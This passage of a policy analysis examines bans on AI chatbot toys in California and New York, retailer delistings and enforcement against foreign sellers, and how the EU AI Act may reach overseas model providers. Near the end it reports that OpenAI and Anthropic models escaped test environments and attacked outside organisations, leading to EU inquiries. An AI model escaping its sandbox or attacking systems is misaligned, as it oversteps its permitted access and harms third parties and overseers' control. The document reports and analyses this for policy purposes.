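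It isn't known which model Kumma used after its return. In March 2026 FoloToy still advertised OpenAI's GPT-5.1, while OpenAI said that the company's access remained revoked. Landymore's *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* suggests that FoloToy may have been lying, may have opened a new account under another name, or may have been running one of the open-weight models that OpenAI lets anyone download. GPT-5.1 is not an open-weight model, so the advertisement would have been false in that last case too. OpenAI could presumably have checked whether FoloToy had a new account, but it did not clarify the matter for PIRG.

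Opening a new account would not have been difficult. PIRG tried signing up as a developer with five providers. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked "no substantive vetting questions" and required little more than an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked what the testers planned to build and whether it was for minors. PIRG then built a simulated AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, taking less than 15 minutes on each.

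Google forbids developers to use its models in products for minors, yet PIRG found at least five toys whose sellers claimed the toys used Gemini. NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* reports more than two dozen toys advertised as running on leading models. Some of these claims may be false, since naming a well-known model helps sell a toy. OpenAI replied that it runs automatic checks for harm to minors and acts against developers who break its rules. It acted against Kumma's developer only after PIRG published its findings.

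### California's ban

California acted first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 867 on 10 September 2026, after the Assembly passed it 74–1 and the Senate unanimously. From 1 January 2027 until 1 January 2031, the law bans making, selling, holding for sale or offering to a retailer any toy that includes a "companion chatbot".

The law, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), counts any physical product as a toy if a company designs, makes or markets it for under-16s to play with. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that answers in a human-like way and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. The definition excludes customer service bots, video game characters that talk only about the game, and ordinary voice assistants in stand-alone speakers.

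People enforce the ban through private lawsuits. The existing law on companion chatbots now covers these toys. It lets a person harmed by a violation ask for a court order, legal fees, and the greater of $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

### New York's ban

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's ban on 24 November 2026. It takes effect on 22 February 2027 and lasts five years. Shops could therefore still sell the toys for Christmas 2026, and Hochul asked parents to think about the risks before buying one.

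The law, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), covers any "AI companion" embedded in or integrated with a children's toy. It uses the federal product safety definition of "children's toy", which covers toys for children 12 or younger. Its definition of "AI companion" comes from a 2025 state law on chatbots that simulate a lasting relationship with the user. Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions* describes AI companions as systems that may remember personal details and adapt their personality to the user.

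Both states thus ban toys that act like companions, so makers may be able to avoid the bans by arguing that a toy can't sustain a relationship. Miko 3's maker could argue this because the robot seemed to forget what a researcher had told it by the next question, except in a chat mode that lasted a few prompts. A court might not agree, given that the robot called itself the child's "friend and companion". Cayla, with its pre-written small talk, would probably be legal in both states.

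New York's attorney general enforces the ban and can seek up to $15,000 a day for each violation without proving that the toy harmed anyone. The FTC's main claim against D-Link failed for lack of such proof.

The law bans anyone from making, distributing or selling a chatbot toy in the state, but its penalty clause mentions only an "operator", meaning a business that operates or provides an AI companion in a toy. FoloToy, the company hardest for the state to reach, clearly fits that definition, while a shop that sells the bear may not. A court could read "provides" broadly enough to include the shop, and the attorney general also has a general power to sue over repeated illegal conduct in business.

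### The argument over a ban

Toy makers have mostly answered critics with assurances about safety and privacy. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, makes a more developed case in *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots*. It objects that the bill could cover tutoring tools and other educational products, and that a ban only postpones the work of writing safety rules.

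Lawmakers partly met the first objection by lowering the bill's age limit for children's products from 18 to 16. That is still well above New York's limit, and California's ban could cover an educational robot for 14-year-olds. PIRG itself accepts that chatbots can help children learn, citing a study of English lessons in primary schools, but notes that researchers want specialised systems for this rather than the general chatbots found in toys.

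Steve Padilla, the California senator who wrote the bill, told Axios that it was not "an anti-technology bill" (*A California lawmaker looks to ban AI chatbots in toys*, 2026). In the press release *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor's Desk*, his office compares the toys with others that must meet safety standards and says the pause gives lawmakers time to write suitable standards. Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the New York bill, sounded less interested in a temporary solution, telling a meeting in March that there was "no way in hell" a teddy bear should have a chatbot in it (City & State, 2026).

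The Reason Foundation's second objection is harder to answer because neither law orders anyone to write the standards. Lawmakers could easily reach 2031 with no better rules than they have now.

Curio's rocket did much better than Kumma, which also supports the makers, since a good standard might let some toys through and stop others. But such a standard would be hard to apply, because a toy can pass a short test and fail after half an hour, and the maker can change the model after the test. A ban is easier to enforce, because an inspector only has to establish that the toy contains a companion chatbot. That seems a fair reason for a temporary ban on a product that few families depend on, provided somebody uses the time to develop better tests.

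### Shops remove the toys

Shops began removing toys before either ban took effect. In November 2026 NBC News tested the Contixo AI Pixie-Paw, a plush cat sold for children as young as three, and the toy described massacres and sexual violence. The broadcaster sent its findings to the shops. Tangermann (2026) reported in *AI-Powered “Safe Roleplay” Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves* on 17 November that Walmart, Target and Macy's had agreed to remove the cat, but Amazon was still selling it.

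Amazon soon followed. Amazon and Walmart also dropped the Alilo bunny and the GoLabs panda after PIRG's report, and Macy's dropped the bunny. Contixo took the cat off its own website. Macy's said it had received no customer complaints about the toys, according to TechSpot's *New York just banned talking toys that run on AI chatbots* (2026). So tests and press questions prompted the removals, much as they had with Cayla.

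On 23 November more than 155 child safety advocates and technology experts asked Amazon and eBay to ban AI toys. Amazon then removed more than the toys that had failed. It delisted toys from Alilo, Curio, Ebloma, GoLabs, Miko and Ropet in the United States, according to Coleman (2026), in *AI toys are facing trouble this holiday season*. It removed Curio's and Miko's toys even though they had done better than Kumma in PIRG's 2025 tests. Toy News Online's *Amazon Pulls AI-Powered Toys From Digital Shelves* (2026) reports that makers must now pass screening and approval before selling AI toys on the site.

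The effects of the bans are hard to separate from those of the publicity. Amazon said it would restrict sales in places where the toys are illegal, a direct response to the new laws. But it removed the six brands nationwide, which New York and California could not have required. Amazon may have wanted to avoid another scandal during the Christmas season, or it may have expected other states to follow. A Maryland bill to regulate AI toys had died, and a federal bill had been introduced, according to Pluribus News' *New York passes 5-year ban on AI toys*.

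### Buying from abroad

A parent in Buffalo can still order a Kumma from FoloToy's website. New York's law bans sales "in this state", and FoloToy might argue that it makes the sale in Asia. That argument would probably fail, because courts can generally hear a case against a company over goods it ships to customers in their state. The attorney general could win a judgment even if FoloToy never appeared in court.

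Collecting the money would be much harder, because a state attorney general has no more power in Singapore or Shenzhen than the FTC. The maximum penalty for one day equals the price of about 150 bears, which would frighten a small seller with money in the United States, but a company without any could ignore it. If the maker has an American subsidiary or affiliate, the attorney general could sue that company, because New York's definition of an operator includes it.

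Private lawsuits under California law are even less useful here. A family could win $1,000 over a $99 bear, but few lawyers would pursue a company in Asia for that amount.

States also cannot stop parcels from abroad, because customs is a federal responsibility. Federal officers stop toys with too much lead or other known hazards, but no federal rule bans AI toys. In the first half of 2025 the Consumer Product Safety Commission issued 498 notices of violation for toys, and 89% of those with a known origin came from China. But according to Murray and colleagues, about four million low-value parcels were arriving each day that year, so even a federal ban would miss many AI toys.

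The remaining way to stop a sale is through the companies a foreign seller depends on. Amazon's promise to restrict sales covers only its own site, so the buyer in Buffalo can still order from the maker's website. A payment company could refuse to handle the order, but neither law requires it to.

New York might also try to treat the model provider as an operator, on the theory that it "provides" the AI companion in the toy. If a court agreed, the attorney general could pursue OpenAI, which has plenty of money in the United States, over a bear sold from Asia. OpenAI would answer that it provides a general model and that FoloToy turned it into a companion. That would be a good defense, especially if OpenAI did not know about the toy. New York's argument would be stronger against a provider that kept serving the maker after a warning, but FoloToy could switch to a model from a company outside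 the United States.

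## Which measures worked

New York and California have not yet enforced their bans on AI toys, so it is too early to judge the bans. The table compares the results of 15 other measures and how long each took.

| Case | Lever | Acted on | Supply stopped | Product or conduct changed | Penalty paid | Lasted | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayla, Germany | Sales ban | Distributor, shops, parents | Yes, but shops were already dropping it | No | None imposed | Yes | 10 weeks from published tests |
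| Cayla, France | Formal notice | Maker in Hong Kong | Not the aim | Yes, in the app and servers | None imposed | Unknown | 18 months |
| VTech, US | Stipulated order | Maker and its US subsidiary | Not the aim | Yes, mostly before the order | $650,000 | Audits until 2038, none published | 26 months from the breach |
| Apitor, US | Stipulated order | Maker in Shenzhen | Not the aim | Promised | Suspended | Unknown | 4 weeks in court |
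| D-Link, US | Lawsuit, then settlement | US subsidiary | Not the aim | Security programme | None imposed | 10 years of assessments | 30 months |
| Hikvision, US | Refusal of radio approval | Maker, when it applies | New models only | No | None imposed | Yes, since 2022 | 20 months from listing |
| Eken, US | Proposed fine | Maker in Hong Kong | At two retailers, after bad press | Flaw fixed, after bad press | No sign of payment | Unknown | Under a year |
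| DeepSeek, Italy | Order to stop using data | Provider in China | In app stores, not on the web | Little | None imposed | Ban in force a year later | 2 days |
| DeepSeek, South Korea | Recommendations | Provider in China | New downloads, for 10 weeks | Yes | None imposed | Under review | 10 weeks |
| DeepSeek, Berlin | Notices to app stores | Apple and Google | No | No | None imposed | No effect to last | No result after 17 months |
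| Clearview, Europe | Fines and deletion orders | Provider in the US | No local customers | No | No sign of payment | No effect to last | Over 4 years so far |
| ChatGPT, Italy | Order to stop using data | OpenAI | For 4 weeks | Yes | Fine annulled | Partly | 4 weeks |
| Grok, Indonesia and Malaysia | Network block | Internet providers | Partly, for 2 to 3 weeks | Safeguards promised | None imposed | Unknown | 2 to 3 weeks |
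| Kumma | Withdrawal by a supplier | Maker in Singapore | For a few weeks | Yes, according to the maker | None imposed | No | 1 day |
| AI toys on Amazon | Delisting | Sellers of six brands | On Amazon in the US | No sign yet | None imposed | Too early to tell | Under 2 weeks from campaigners' letter |

### Shops, app stores and customs

Measures that relied on a gatekeeper, or on a supplier like OpenAI, usually stopped supply within days or weeks. They seldom improved the product, because a shop that drops a faulty toy has no reason to help the maker repair it. Berlin was the worst exception on speed, because Apple and Google could refuse its notices at little risk.

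Supply also tends to return through another seller or website. The OECD's *Online product safety sweep report* describes an October 2021 sweep in which authorities in 21 countries looked for, among other things, products that regulators had banned or recalled. They found 1,044 of 1,196 (87%) still on sale, according to the OECD's *Put product safety first*. One remaining offer may have been enough for a product to count, so the figure doesn't measure how much people still bought.

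A smaller check compared platforms by following up 23 warnings that the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) issued over six months about dangerous products offered by outside sellers on Amazon. *Strengthening Product Safety Enforcement on Chinese E-commerce Platforms* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, found none of the products still on Amazon, but found seven of them, or indistinguishable copies, on Temu, SHEIN or AliExpress. On Temu, a different seller offered a cordless drill with the same brand name as one that the CPSC had warned could explode. The company that the CPSC had named as the drill's manufacturer listed only silver jewellery among its products. The comparison probably makes Amazon look better than it should, because the warnings concerned goods sold there and so gave Amazon the most reason to check its listings.

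Toy Industries of Europe's *The online toy safety gap* (2025) tested toys in a laboratory, including some that resembled products already found unsafe. The trade body bought 70 unbranded toys from sellers outside the EU on seven platforms and found that 96% broke EU rules and 86% had serious safety faults, most often small parts that could choke a child. Its members compete with these sellers, and it deliberately left out known brands, so the percentages do not describe online toys in general. But ten of the toys looked identical to ones that had failed its tests in 2024 and were still on the same platforms, and all ten failed again. The trade body also bought toy giraffes like one that a marketplace had delisted after an EU safety alert. They came from three apparently different sellers on three platforms, and the suction cups came off all three.

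Gatekeepers such as shops may screen products better when the law clearly requires them to. Since April 2024, British law has required makers of connected devices to publish a way to report security flaws and to say how quickly they will respond. Shops must make sure the devices they stock comply. Panesar, Neve and colleagues (2026), in *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT*, checked the makers of popular devices at shops in several countries. At three British chains, Currys, John Lewis and Argos, all 15 makers had a reporting policy. At Amazon UK, nine of 15 did.

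The law can't explain all of the increase, because the share of makers with a reporting policy also rose across the American retailers in the sample, from 45% in 2024 to 77% in 2025, without an equivalent American law. Some of that rise may come from a change in method. The researchers capped each shop at 15 makers in 2025, after counting 29 at Walmart the year before, and the most popular products probably come from better-organised companies. A reporting policy is also only a web page, which doesn't show that anyone fixes the flaws.

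Customs officers are gatekeepers too, but they have far too many parcels to check. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *At the border*, product checks in the EU fell from 203 per million imported items in 2022 to 65 in 2025. The number of checks rose from roughly 300,000 to 390,000, but imports grew from 1.5 billion items to nearly six billion. The European Commission's *Large scale EU customs control action* (2026) reports that customs refused 13 items per million in 2024. In a special operation on 20,000 toys and small electronics, more than half broke EU rules, and 84% of the items selected for laboratory testing were found to be dangerous. Officers probably picked suspicious goods for testing, so the 84% can't represent all parcels, but the gap between 13 in a million and more than half is too large for that to explain.

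### Products already in people's homes

Recall studies give some idea of how many dangerous products stay in use after a ban. Kids In Danger's *Recall Reality* (2024) used US freedom of information requests to get company reports on 96 recalls of children's products from 2022. Only 34 reports had at least nine months of usable data. On average, the companies had dealt with 22% of the units customers had bought. The figure for all units, including stock still in shops, was about twice as high.

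The 34 recalls were not a random sample. Companies had used a legal right to black out 23 of the other reports, and those recalls covered on average 4.7 times as many units as the ones with complete data. The missing recalls may have gone better or worse. Electrical Safety First's older *Review of the UK product recall system* similarly put returns of recalled electrical products at 10–20%. The OECD's *Product recalls* mentions response rates as low as 3% in some countries. The European Commission's *Behavioural Study on Strategies to Maximise the Effectiveness of Product Recalls* (2021) reports that people often don't hear of a recall or don't act on it.

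Recalls usually offer a refund or a repair, but the Bundesnetzagentur asked German parents to destroy their Cayla dolls without compensation, so probably fewer than a fifth did. Measures that act on the server reach many more devices. When VTech took Learning Lodge offline, it cut off every toy that depended on it, whether or not the parents had heard about it.

### Orders and fines

Orders against VTech and D-Link, which both had a local presence, changed how they had to run their security, but each case took more than two years and cost the company little. A local presence can occasionally lead to much harsher penalties. In a review of its work, the CPSC reports the first criminal sentences under the US product safety law, against executives of a Chinese electronics firm's American subsidiary. Prosecutors could not have done the same to managers who stayed in China.

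Companies with no local presence also changed their conduct, sometimes faster, which is the more serious problem for this generalisation. Genesis did so in France, OpenAI in Italy and DeepSeek in South Korea. A regulator with no local entity to act against can still get changes if the company wants to stay in the market.

A local presence matters more for collecting fines, though even then collection is slow. Ireland is the European base of many American technology companies. Digital Watch's *Billions in data protection fines remain unpaid* reports that Ireland's privacy regulator has imposed €4.04 billion in fines since 2020 and collected €20 million, about 0.5%. The rest is under appeal. Ireland may eventually collect much of this money, whereas the regulators that fined Clearview have no obvious way to collect theirs.

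None of the companies in these cases is known to have paid a fine in a country where it had no presence. The best evidence that regulators can still influence such companies is a recall. The CPSC can't force a foreign seller to recall a product, so it publishes a warning instead. In July 2024 it warned about battery chargers from Shenzhen Haitan Technology, which had ignored its requests. Five months later, according to California Insider's *Injuries From Recalled Products Hit Highest Level in 8 Years*, the company agreed to recall 34,600 chargers and refund the buyers. Shops may have pressured it, but its reasons aren't public.

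Many companies never agree to a recall, and the agency issues a warning instead. The Consumer Federation of America's *The Growing Challenge of E-Commerce and Product Safety* (2025) counted three of these warnings in 2020 and 64 in 2024, 42 of them about products from China. PIRG's *Safe at Home* (2025) counted 63 warnings and 305 recalls in 2024, so companies refused or ignored the agency in about one case in six. In 2025 there were 422 recalls, and Mays (2026), in *An Analysis of Consumer Product Recalls in 2025*, calculated that there would have been 541 if every company named in a warning had cooperated, so companies did not cooperate in more than one case in five.

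The agency may account for some of the increase, since it now takes pride in issuing a record number of warnings. The CPSC (2025) said that nearly 66% of that year's recalls and warnings involved products from China. It is hard to tell how much worse Chinese products are without knowing China's share of everything Americans buy. All these figures cover swimming pools and drills as well as toys.

### What explains the differences

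Whether a company complies seems to depend a good deal on how much it would have to give up. DeepSeek accepted most of South Korea's modest requests but not Berlin's demand to stop sending data to China, and Clearview left the Canadian market rather than delete Canadians' facial data. ITIF's *CPSC Is Tough on Chinese Factories* (2026) similarly argues that online marketplaces spend too little on safety checks when their priority is rapid growth.

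However, makers don't always comply even when a requirement costs them little. A page for reporting security flaws costs almost nothing, yet only 40.5% of the 491 device makers that Panesar and colleagues examined had a way to report them. Only 27.7% also said when they would respond, as British law requires. Among makers based in Asia, the share with a reporting channel rose only from 34.0% in 2024 to 34.5% in 2025, while in Europe it rose from 39.8% to 46.5%. Some makers were impossible to contact. Teewix, a brand the researchers found on Walmart's website, had its own site, which appeared to sell trousers.

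Companies also need a reason to comply, and the most common one is access to a valuable market. The effect of market access is hard to separate from that of a foothold, because companies with many customers in a country tend to open an office there, as VTech did. Apitor helps separate the two, since it signed an American court order although it apparently had no American office. Clearview, an American company, is the clearest example of what a foothold adds, because it settled with Americans who sued it in the United States but has apparently paid European regulators nothing.

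The number of gatekeepers affects whether a measure lasts. An app removed from both big app stores has few other routes to new users, but a toy removed from one shop can move to another. Agence Europe's *EU market is still facing an upsurge in non-compliant small packages* (2026) reports that Shein, Temu, AliExpress and Amazon account for more than 90% of small parcels entering the EU. Supervising four companies is much easier than checking billions of parcels. But each company has a great many sellers, and a banned product can return under another seller's name, as drones resembling DJI's have done in the United States.

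Gatekeepers also act more readily on rules they can apply themselves, which probably explains why Apple and Google removed Wildec's dating apps but refused Berlin's request. The TikTok law was both clear and backed by enormous penalties, so it doesn't show how much clarity matters on its own.

But a rule that is easy to check can also be easy to satisfy on paper. Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes results of its first product surveillance test* (2025) reports on a 2025 check of more than 1,700 products for young children. The platforms' listings identified the product correctly in 95% of cases but often omitted details of its origin or maker. Toy Industries of Europe found that 65 of the 70 listings it checked named a responsible company in the EU, but 11 products carried a different name and 20 had no name or address at all. Platforms don't have to verify these details. Eight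 of the named companies were responsible for 38 of the toys, all unsafe, so an authority that investigated those eight could deal with over half the sample.

### How far to trust the comparison

Fifteen measures are too few to separate the effects of five explanations, particularly when the same company appears in several rows. The judgments about cost and clarity rest on a few pairs of cases, such as DeepSeek in Seoul and in Berlin, that also differ in other ways.

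The table also includes only cases that somebody published. The Bundesnetzagentur, for example, asks for corrective action far more often than it bans a product, and few people outside the industry will have heard of most of those requests. Companies therefore probably comply without publicity more often than the table suggests. Failures can go unreported too, and the outcomes of the FTC's letter to BabyBus and Hong Kong's check on VTech remain unknown. Small sellers that no authority has investigated are missing from the table.

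There is also no proper comparison group. The British and American shops come closest, but makers that sell in both countries may publish one policy for everyone, so the British law could have raised the American figures too. New York's ban might have offered a cleaner test, because shops in New Jersey can still sell AI toys, but Amazon has already weakened that comparison by no longer selling six brands anywhere in the country.

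## What the cases predict for rules on overseas AI providers

New York can order a shop to stop selling AI toys, but a foreign AI model can reach people by several routes at once, and closing one usually leaves the others open. The cases about dolls, cameras and apps are a good guide to most of these routes, but a poor one to open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and copy.

### Six routes to the user

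Suppose a company in Hangzhou develops a large language model. It has no office, staff or money in the EU. It sells access to the model and also publishes the weights, the numbers that training produced, as a free download. The European Commission decides that the model gives criminals practical help breaking into hospital computers. It wants the model off the European market, but the company does not answer.

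| Route | Gatekeeper | Closest device lever | What escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider's own app | Apple and Google | Delisting | Installed and side-loaded copies |
| The provider's website | Internet providers | Network blocking | Users with a VPN |
| Paid programming interface | Business customers and payment companies in the EU | Fines on local customers | Access through resellers abroad |
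| A local cloud company's servers | The cloud company | Sales ban on a local distributor | Copies on clouds outside the EU |
| Download of open weights | Hugging Face and similar sites | Recall | Every copy already downloaded |
| A part inside another product | Importers, shops and customs | Sales ban and customs refusal | Parcels sent straight to buyers |

Apple and Google could remove the company's app within hours, but both refused when Berlin's privacy regulator asked them to remove DeepSeek's. The Commission is in a stronger legal position because it could issue an order, while Berlin's notice was only a request. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), its AI Office enforces the rules for a chatbot whenever the same company also provides the model underneath. In those cases, the AI Act gives the office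 the powers of a market surveillance authority. If nothing else will remove a serious risk, such an authority can order a website to take down an offer and, if the site refuses, have access to the site blocked. The Commission doesn't appear to have tried this on an app store, and a store could challenge the order in court.

Blocking the company's website would involve internet providers in 27 countries, and national authorities would probably have to instruct them. Indonesians were still using Grok days after a block. Anyone who wanted to use the model to attack hospitals would presumably know how to get around a block with a VPN.

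A programming interface lets a paying customer's software send text to the model and receive a reply. A regulator can easily act against a software firm in Lyon that builds the model into its product, much as Sweden's privacy authority fined the Swedish police for using Clearview. The firm also has a business to protect, so a warning letter may be enough. A reseller outside the EU is harder to deal with, because it can pass requests to Hangzhou without telling its customers which model produces the replies.

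Once a model's weights are public, a cloud company can run it on its own servers in Frankfurt without the developer's involvement. Microsoft and Amazon offered DeepSeek's R1 model to their cloud customers soon after its release in January 2025. When a model is hosted this way, users' questions never reach China, which removes Berlin's objection to DeepSeek's app. The Commission can also write to a large company with European subsidiaries.

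Microsoft went further and released a retrained version of R1 under its own name, MAI-DS-R1. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a scoreboard run by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, lists Microsoft as that model's provider, with a public summary of its training data. Microsoft's position is similar to that of the Dutch toy chain, which becomes the manufacturer of a doll made in Shenzhen when it puts its own label on it. But under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If a cloud company hosts an unaltered copy of R1, DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, would therefore usually remain the provider.

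### Why nobody can recall open weights

Hugging Face could delete the files if the Commission asked, but it would have no control over copies that people had already downloaded. Each copy is complete, works without an internet connection and can be altered or passed on. Other sites, including Chinese ones, would also have copies.

Recalls of children's products reach about a fifth of the units that customers have bought. A recall of model weights would do worse, because nobody has a list of the people who downloaded them, and sending a file back does not remove it from the sender's computer. VTech could cut off its toys by taking Learning Lodge offline, but the company in Hangzhou cannot disable copies of its model that people have already downloaded. It could not fully obey the Commission even if it wanted to, whereas in the device cases the trouble was usually a company that would not cooperate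 or that nobody could find.

Asking Hugging Face to delete the files would still do some good. The largest models need several expensive processors, so most people use them on somebody else's servers, and the owners of those servers in Europe would probably stop offering a model the Commission had condemned. Ordinary users would then mostly lose access to it, but a criminal group with rented machines would keep it, as would anyone using a model small enough for a laptop.

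### Models built into products

The last route is a product with the model inside it, such as a talking lamp from Shenzhen. Customs officers, importers and marketplaces can stop the lamp about as well as they can stop a doll. The Commission's guidelines are also meant to keep the model's developer from avoiding the law by dealing only with a factory in China. If the factory's lamp goes on sale in the EU, the developer counts as having put its model on the EU market, unless it has clearly excluded the EU. If the developer has done so, the lamp maker takes over the duties of a model provider.

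Some developers already exclude Europe from their licences. Tencent, a Chinese technology group, released the weights of its HunyuanVideo model in December 2024 under a licence that does not apply in the EU, Britain or South Korea. Such a clause is easy to add but does not prevent anyone from downloading the files. It also shifts the legal duties from a very large company to any small manufacturer, such as a lamp maker, that ignores it.

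### What the AI Act requires of foreign providers

The EU's AI Act covers any provider that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks and be built into many products. As a rough test, the Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. Offering a model through an app, a website, a programming interface or a free download counts as putting it on the market.

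Every provider must have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the content it trained on. Most must also keep technical documentation for the authorities and for companies that build on the model. Much heavier duties apply to providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. These providers must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

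These duties took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* set a deadline of 2 August 2027 for models already on the market. DeepSeek therefore has until then to make the original R1 comply, although millions of people have used it since January 2025.

A provider outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in writing before it puts a model on the market. The representative keeps the technical documentation for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions. Under Article 54 of the Act, a representative that has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules must resign and immediately tell the AI Office why. The Commission may therefore get warnings from representatives, though a firm that earns fees from many providers may be slow to report one of them.

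Friedl, a lawyer at Taylor Wessing, notes that providers of high-risk AI systems have largely the same duty (2025). EU medical device law makes the representative liable for defective devices, alongside the foreign manufacturer, if the manufacturer neglects its duties. The AI Act has no such rule for model providers. The Commission therefore gets an address and a set of documents from the representative, but cannot collect money from it.

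The Act exempts open-source models from the representative and documentation duties. To qualify, a model must have public weights and a licence that lets anyone use, modify and share it, and the provider must not charge for access. A model does not qualify if its licence forbids commercial use or requires large companies to buy a separate licence. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, so the Hangzhou company would need a representative if its model passed the 10²⁵ threshold, even though the download was free.

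A maker of wireless cameras must apply for American radio approval before it can sell them, but a model developer can upload its weights without asking any regulator. The provider of a large model must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but if it doesn't, the Commission will learn of the model only if someone at the AI Office notices it.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

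The Commission could not punish a provider for breaking these rules until 2 August 2026. Since that date, it can also demand documents and evaluate a model itself. Article 93 of the Act lets it ask a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If a provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments during talks, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

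The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect in August, sets out the procedure. The Commission's evaluators can request access to a model's source code, its weights and the infrastructure that runs it, up to the level the provider's own employees have. They can require the provider to turn off logging so that it can't see what they test. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market over an apparent violation before opening formal proceedings. A provider facing a fine has at least 21 days to respond, in no more than 50 pages.

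These powers are strong compared with those regulators had in the device cases. The FTC lost its main claim against D-Link because it could not identify anyone who had been harmed, and Hong Kong's privacy commissioner could not fine VTech.

They depend on a fine, however. Under Article 101, a provider that breaks the rules, withholds information, refuses access or ignores a request to withdraw a model can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies to any company with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission has five years to collect after a fine becomes final, and courts in the EU will help it, but courts in China almost certainly won't. If the company in Hangzhou has no European customers that it wants to keep, the request to withdraw its model is no more enforceable than the French fine against Clearview.

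The AI Office is also small for the job. According to Agence Europe, about 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety.

### Who has signed, and who has a representative

The Commission has also tried to encourage compliance. Its code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary set of measures that providers can follow to show they meet their duties. Signing reduces the paperwork, and the Commission can take a signatory's commitments into account when it sets a fine. Providers that don't sign have to explain how they comply by other means and can expect more questions.

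Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* now lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. No major Chinese developer is on the list, and neither is Meta, which called the code a restriction on innovation.

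Meta did sign a separate code on labelling AI-generated content in 2026, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*. Labels are a modest addition to Meta's products, while the model code affects how the company trains and documents its AI. Meta's choices fit the pattern in the device cases, where companies accepted cheap demands and resisted expensive ones.

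The Commission doesn't appear to publish a list of representatives, but its form for the training summary has a space to name the provider's representative. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) lists EDSR, a firm in Tallinn. OpenAI has an Irish subsidiary that could act as its representative. DeepSeek appointed a firm in Vienna as its representative under the GDPR, but it isn't publicly clear whether that firm also represents it under the AI Act.

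Chinese developers have met at least one of the Act's requirements. DeepSeek has published a training summary for its V4 model, and ByteDance has done so for several of its models. The AI Accountability Lab gave DeepSeek's summary a D+ on both of its grades, but Microsoft got a D and an F for one of its own. The lab's post *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found weak compliance across the industry. It also found that no provider had listed the websites it had copied, although the form asks for them. Companies inside and outside China seem willing to fill in the form but reluctant to include information that could support a copyright claim.

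### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The first test of the new powers involves two American companies. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic said a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations.

The Commission had begun sending formal requests for information by early September. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the Commission did not name the recipients and did not write to every provider, because it was already in close contact with some. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified OpenAI and Anthropic as the companies under inquiry. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both had already handed over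 documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient. Its questions covered security, including whether the companies test models in environments the models can't escape.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could begin in December 2026 or January 2027. The Commission would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies. It also wanted to know whether the agents had affected any organisations in the EU.

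The companies have a serious legal defence, because the Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during testing. The Commission can answer that, under its guidelines, a model's life cycle begins with its main training run, and the provider must keep assessing risks from then on. The guidelines also include cyberattacks among the serious incidents that a provider must report. But the guidelines are not legally binding, and a court could easily prefer the wording of the exemption, particularly if the models involved were never released.

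Neither company is likely to ignore the Commission while they argue about this. Both have offices in Dublin and many European customers, so the Commission could collect a fine of 3% of turnover. They are first in line for investigation for the same reasons, and because they signed the code, disclosed the incidents and answer letters. The AI Office is also watching DeepSeek over government surveillance, military uses and criminal misuse, according to MLex's *China's DeepSeek faces EU AI Office regulatory scrutiny across range of risks*, but the office has not announced a formal step against the company. If only companies that have an EU office and disclose incidents face investigations, other companies will have less reason to open an office there or disclose incidents.

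### South Korea's smaller fine

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and also covers foreign companies whose conduct affects Korean users. A company without an address in the country must appoint a domestic representative if it meets any one of three thresholds: total revenue of 1 trillion won (about $700 million) in the previous year, AI service revenue of 10 billion won, or an average of a million daily users in Korea. The representative submits the company's safety reports to the science ministry, and the law treats the representative's violations as the company's own.

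The EU's rule depends on what a model can do and how the provider releases it, while South Korea's depends mostly on the size of the business. A small foreign company with a powerful model might need a representative in the EU but not in South Korea. A developer that only publishes weights probably has no daily users to count.

The size of a fine probably matters little to a company that no court can reach. The Korean act sets a maximum fine of 30 million won (about $20,000) for failing to appoint a representative, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The EU's €15 million is several hundred times as much. Yet South Korea's privacy regulator got more from DeepSeek in ten weeks than any European authority has, using recommendations and no fine.

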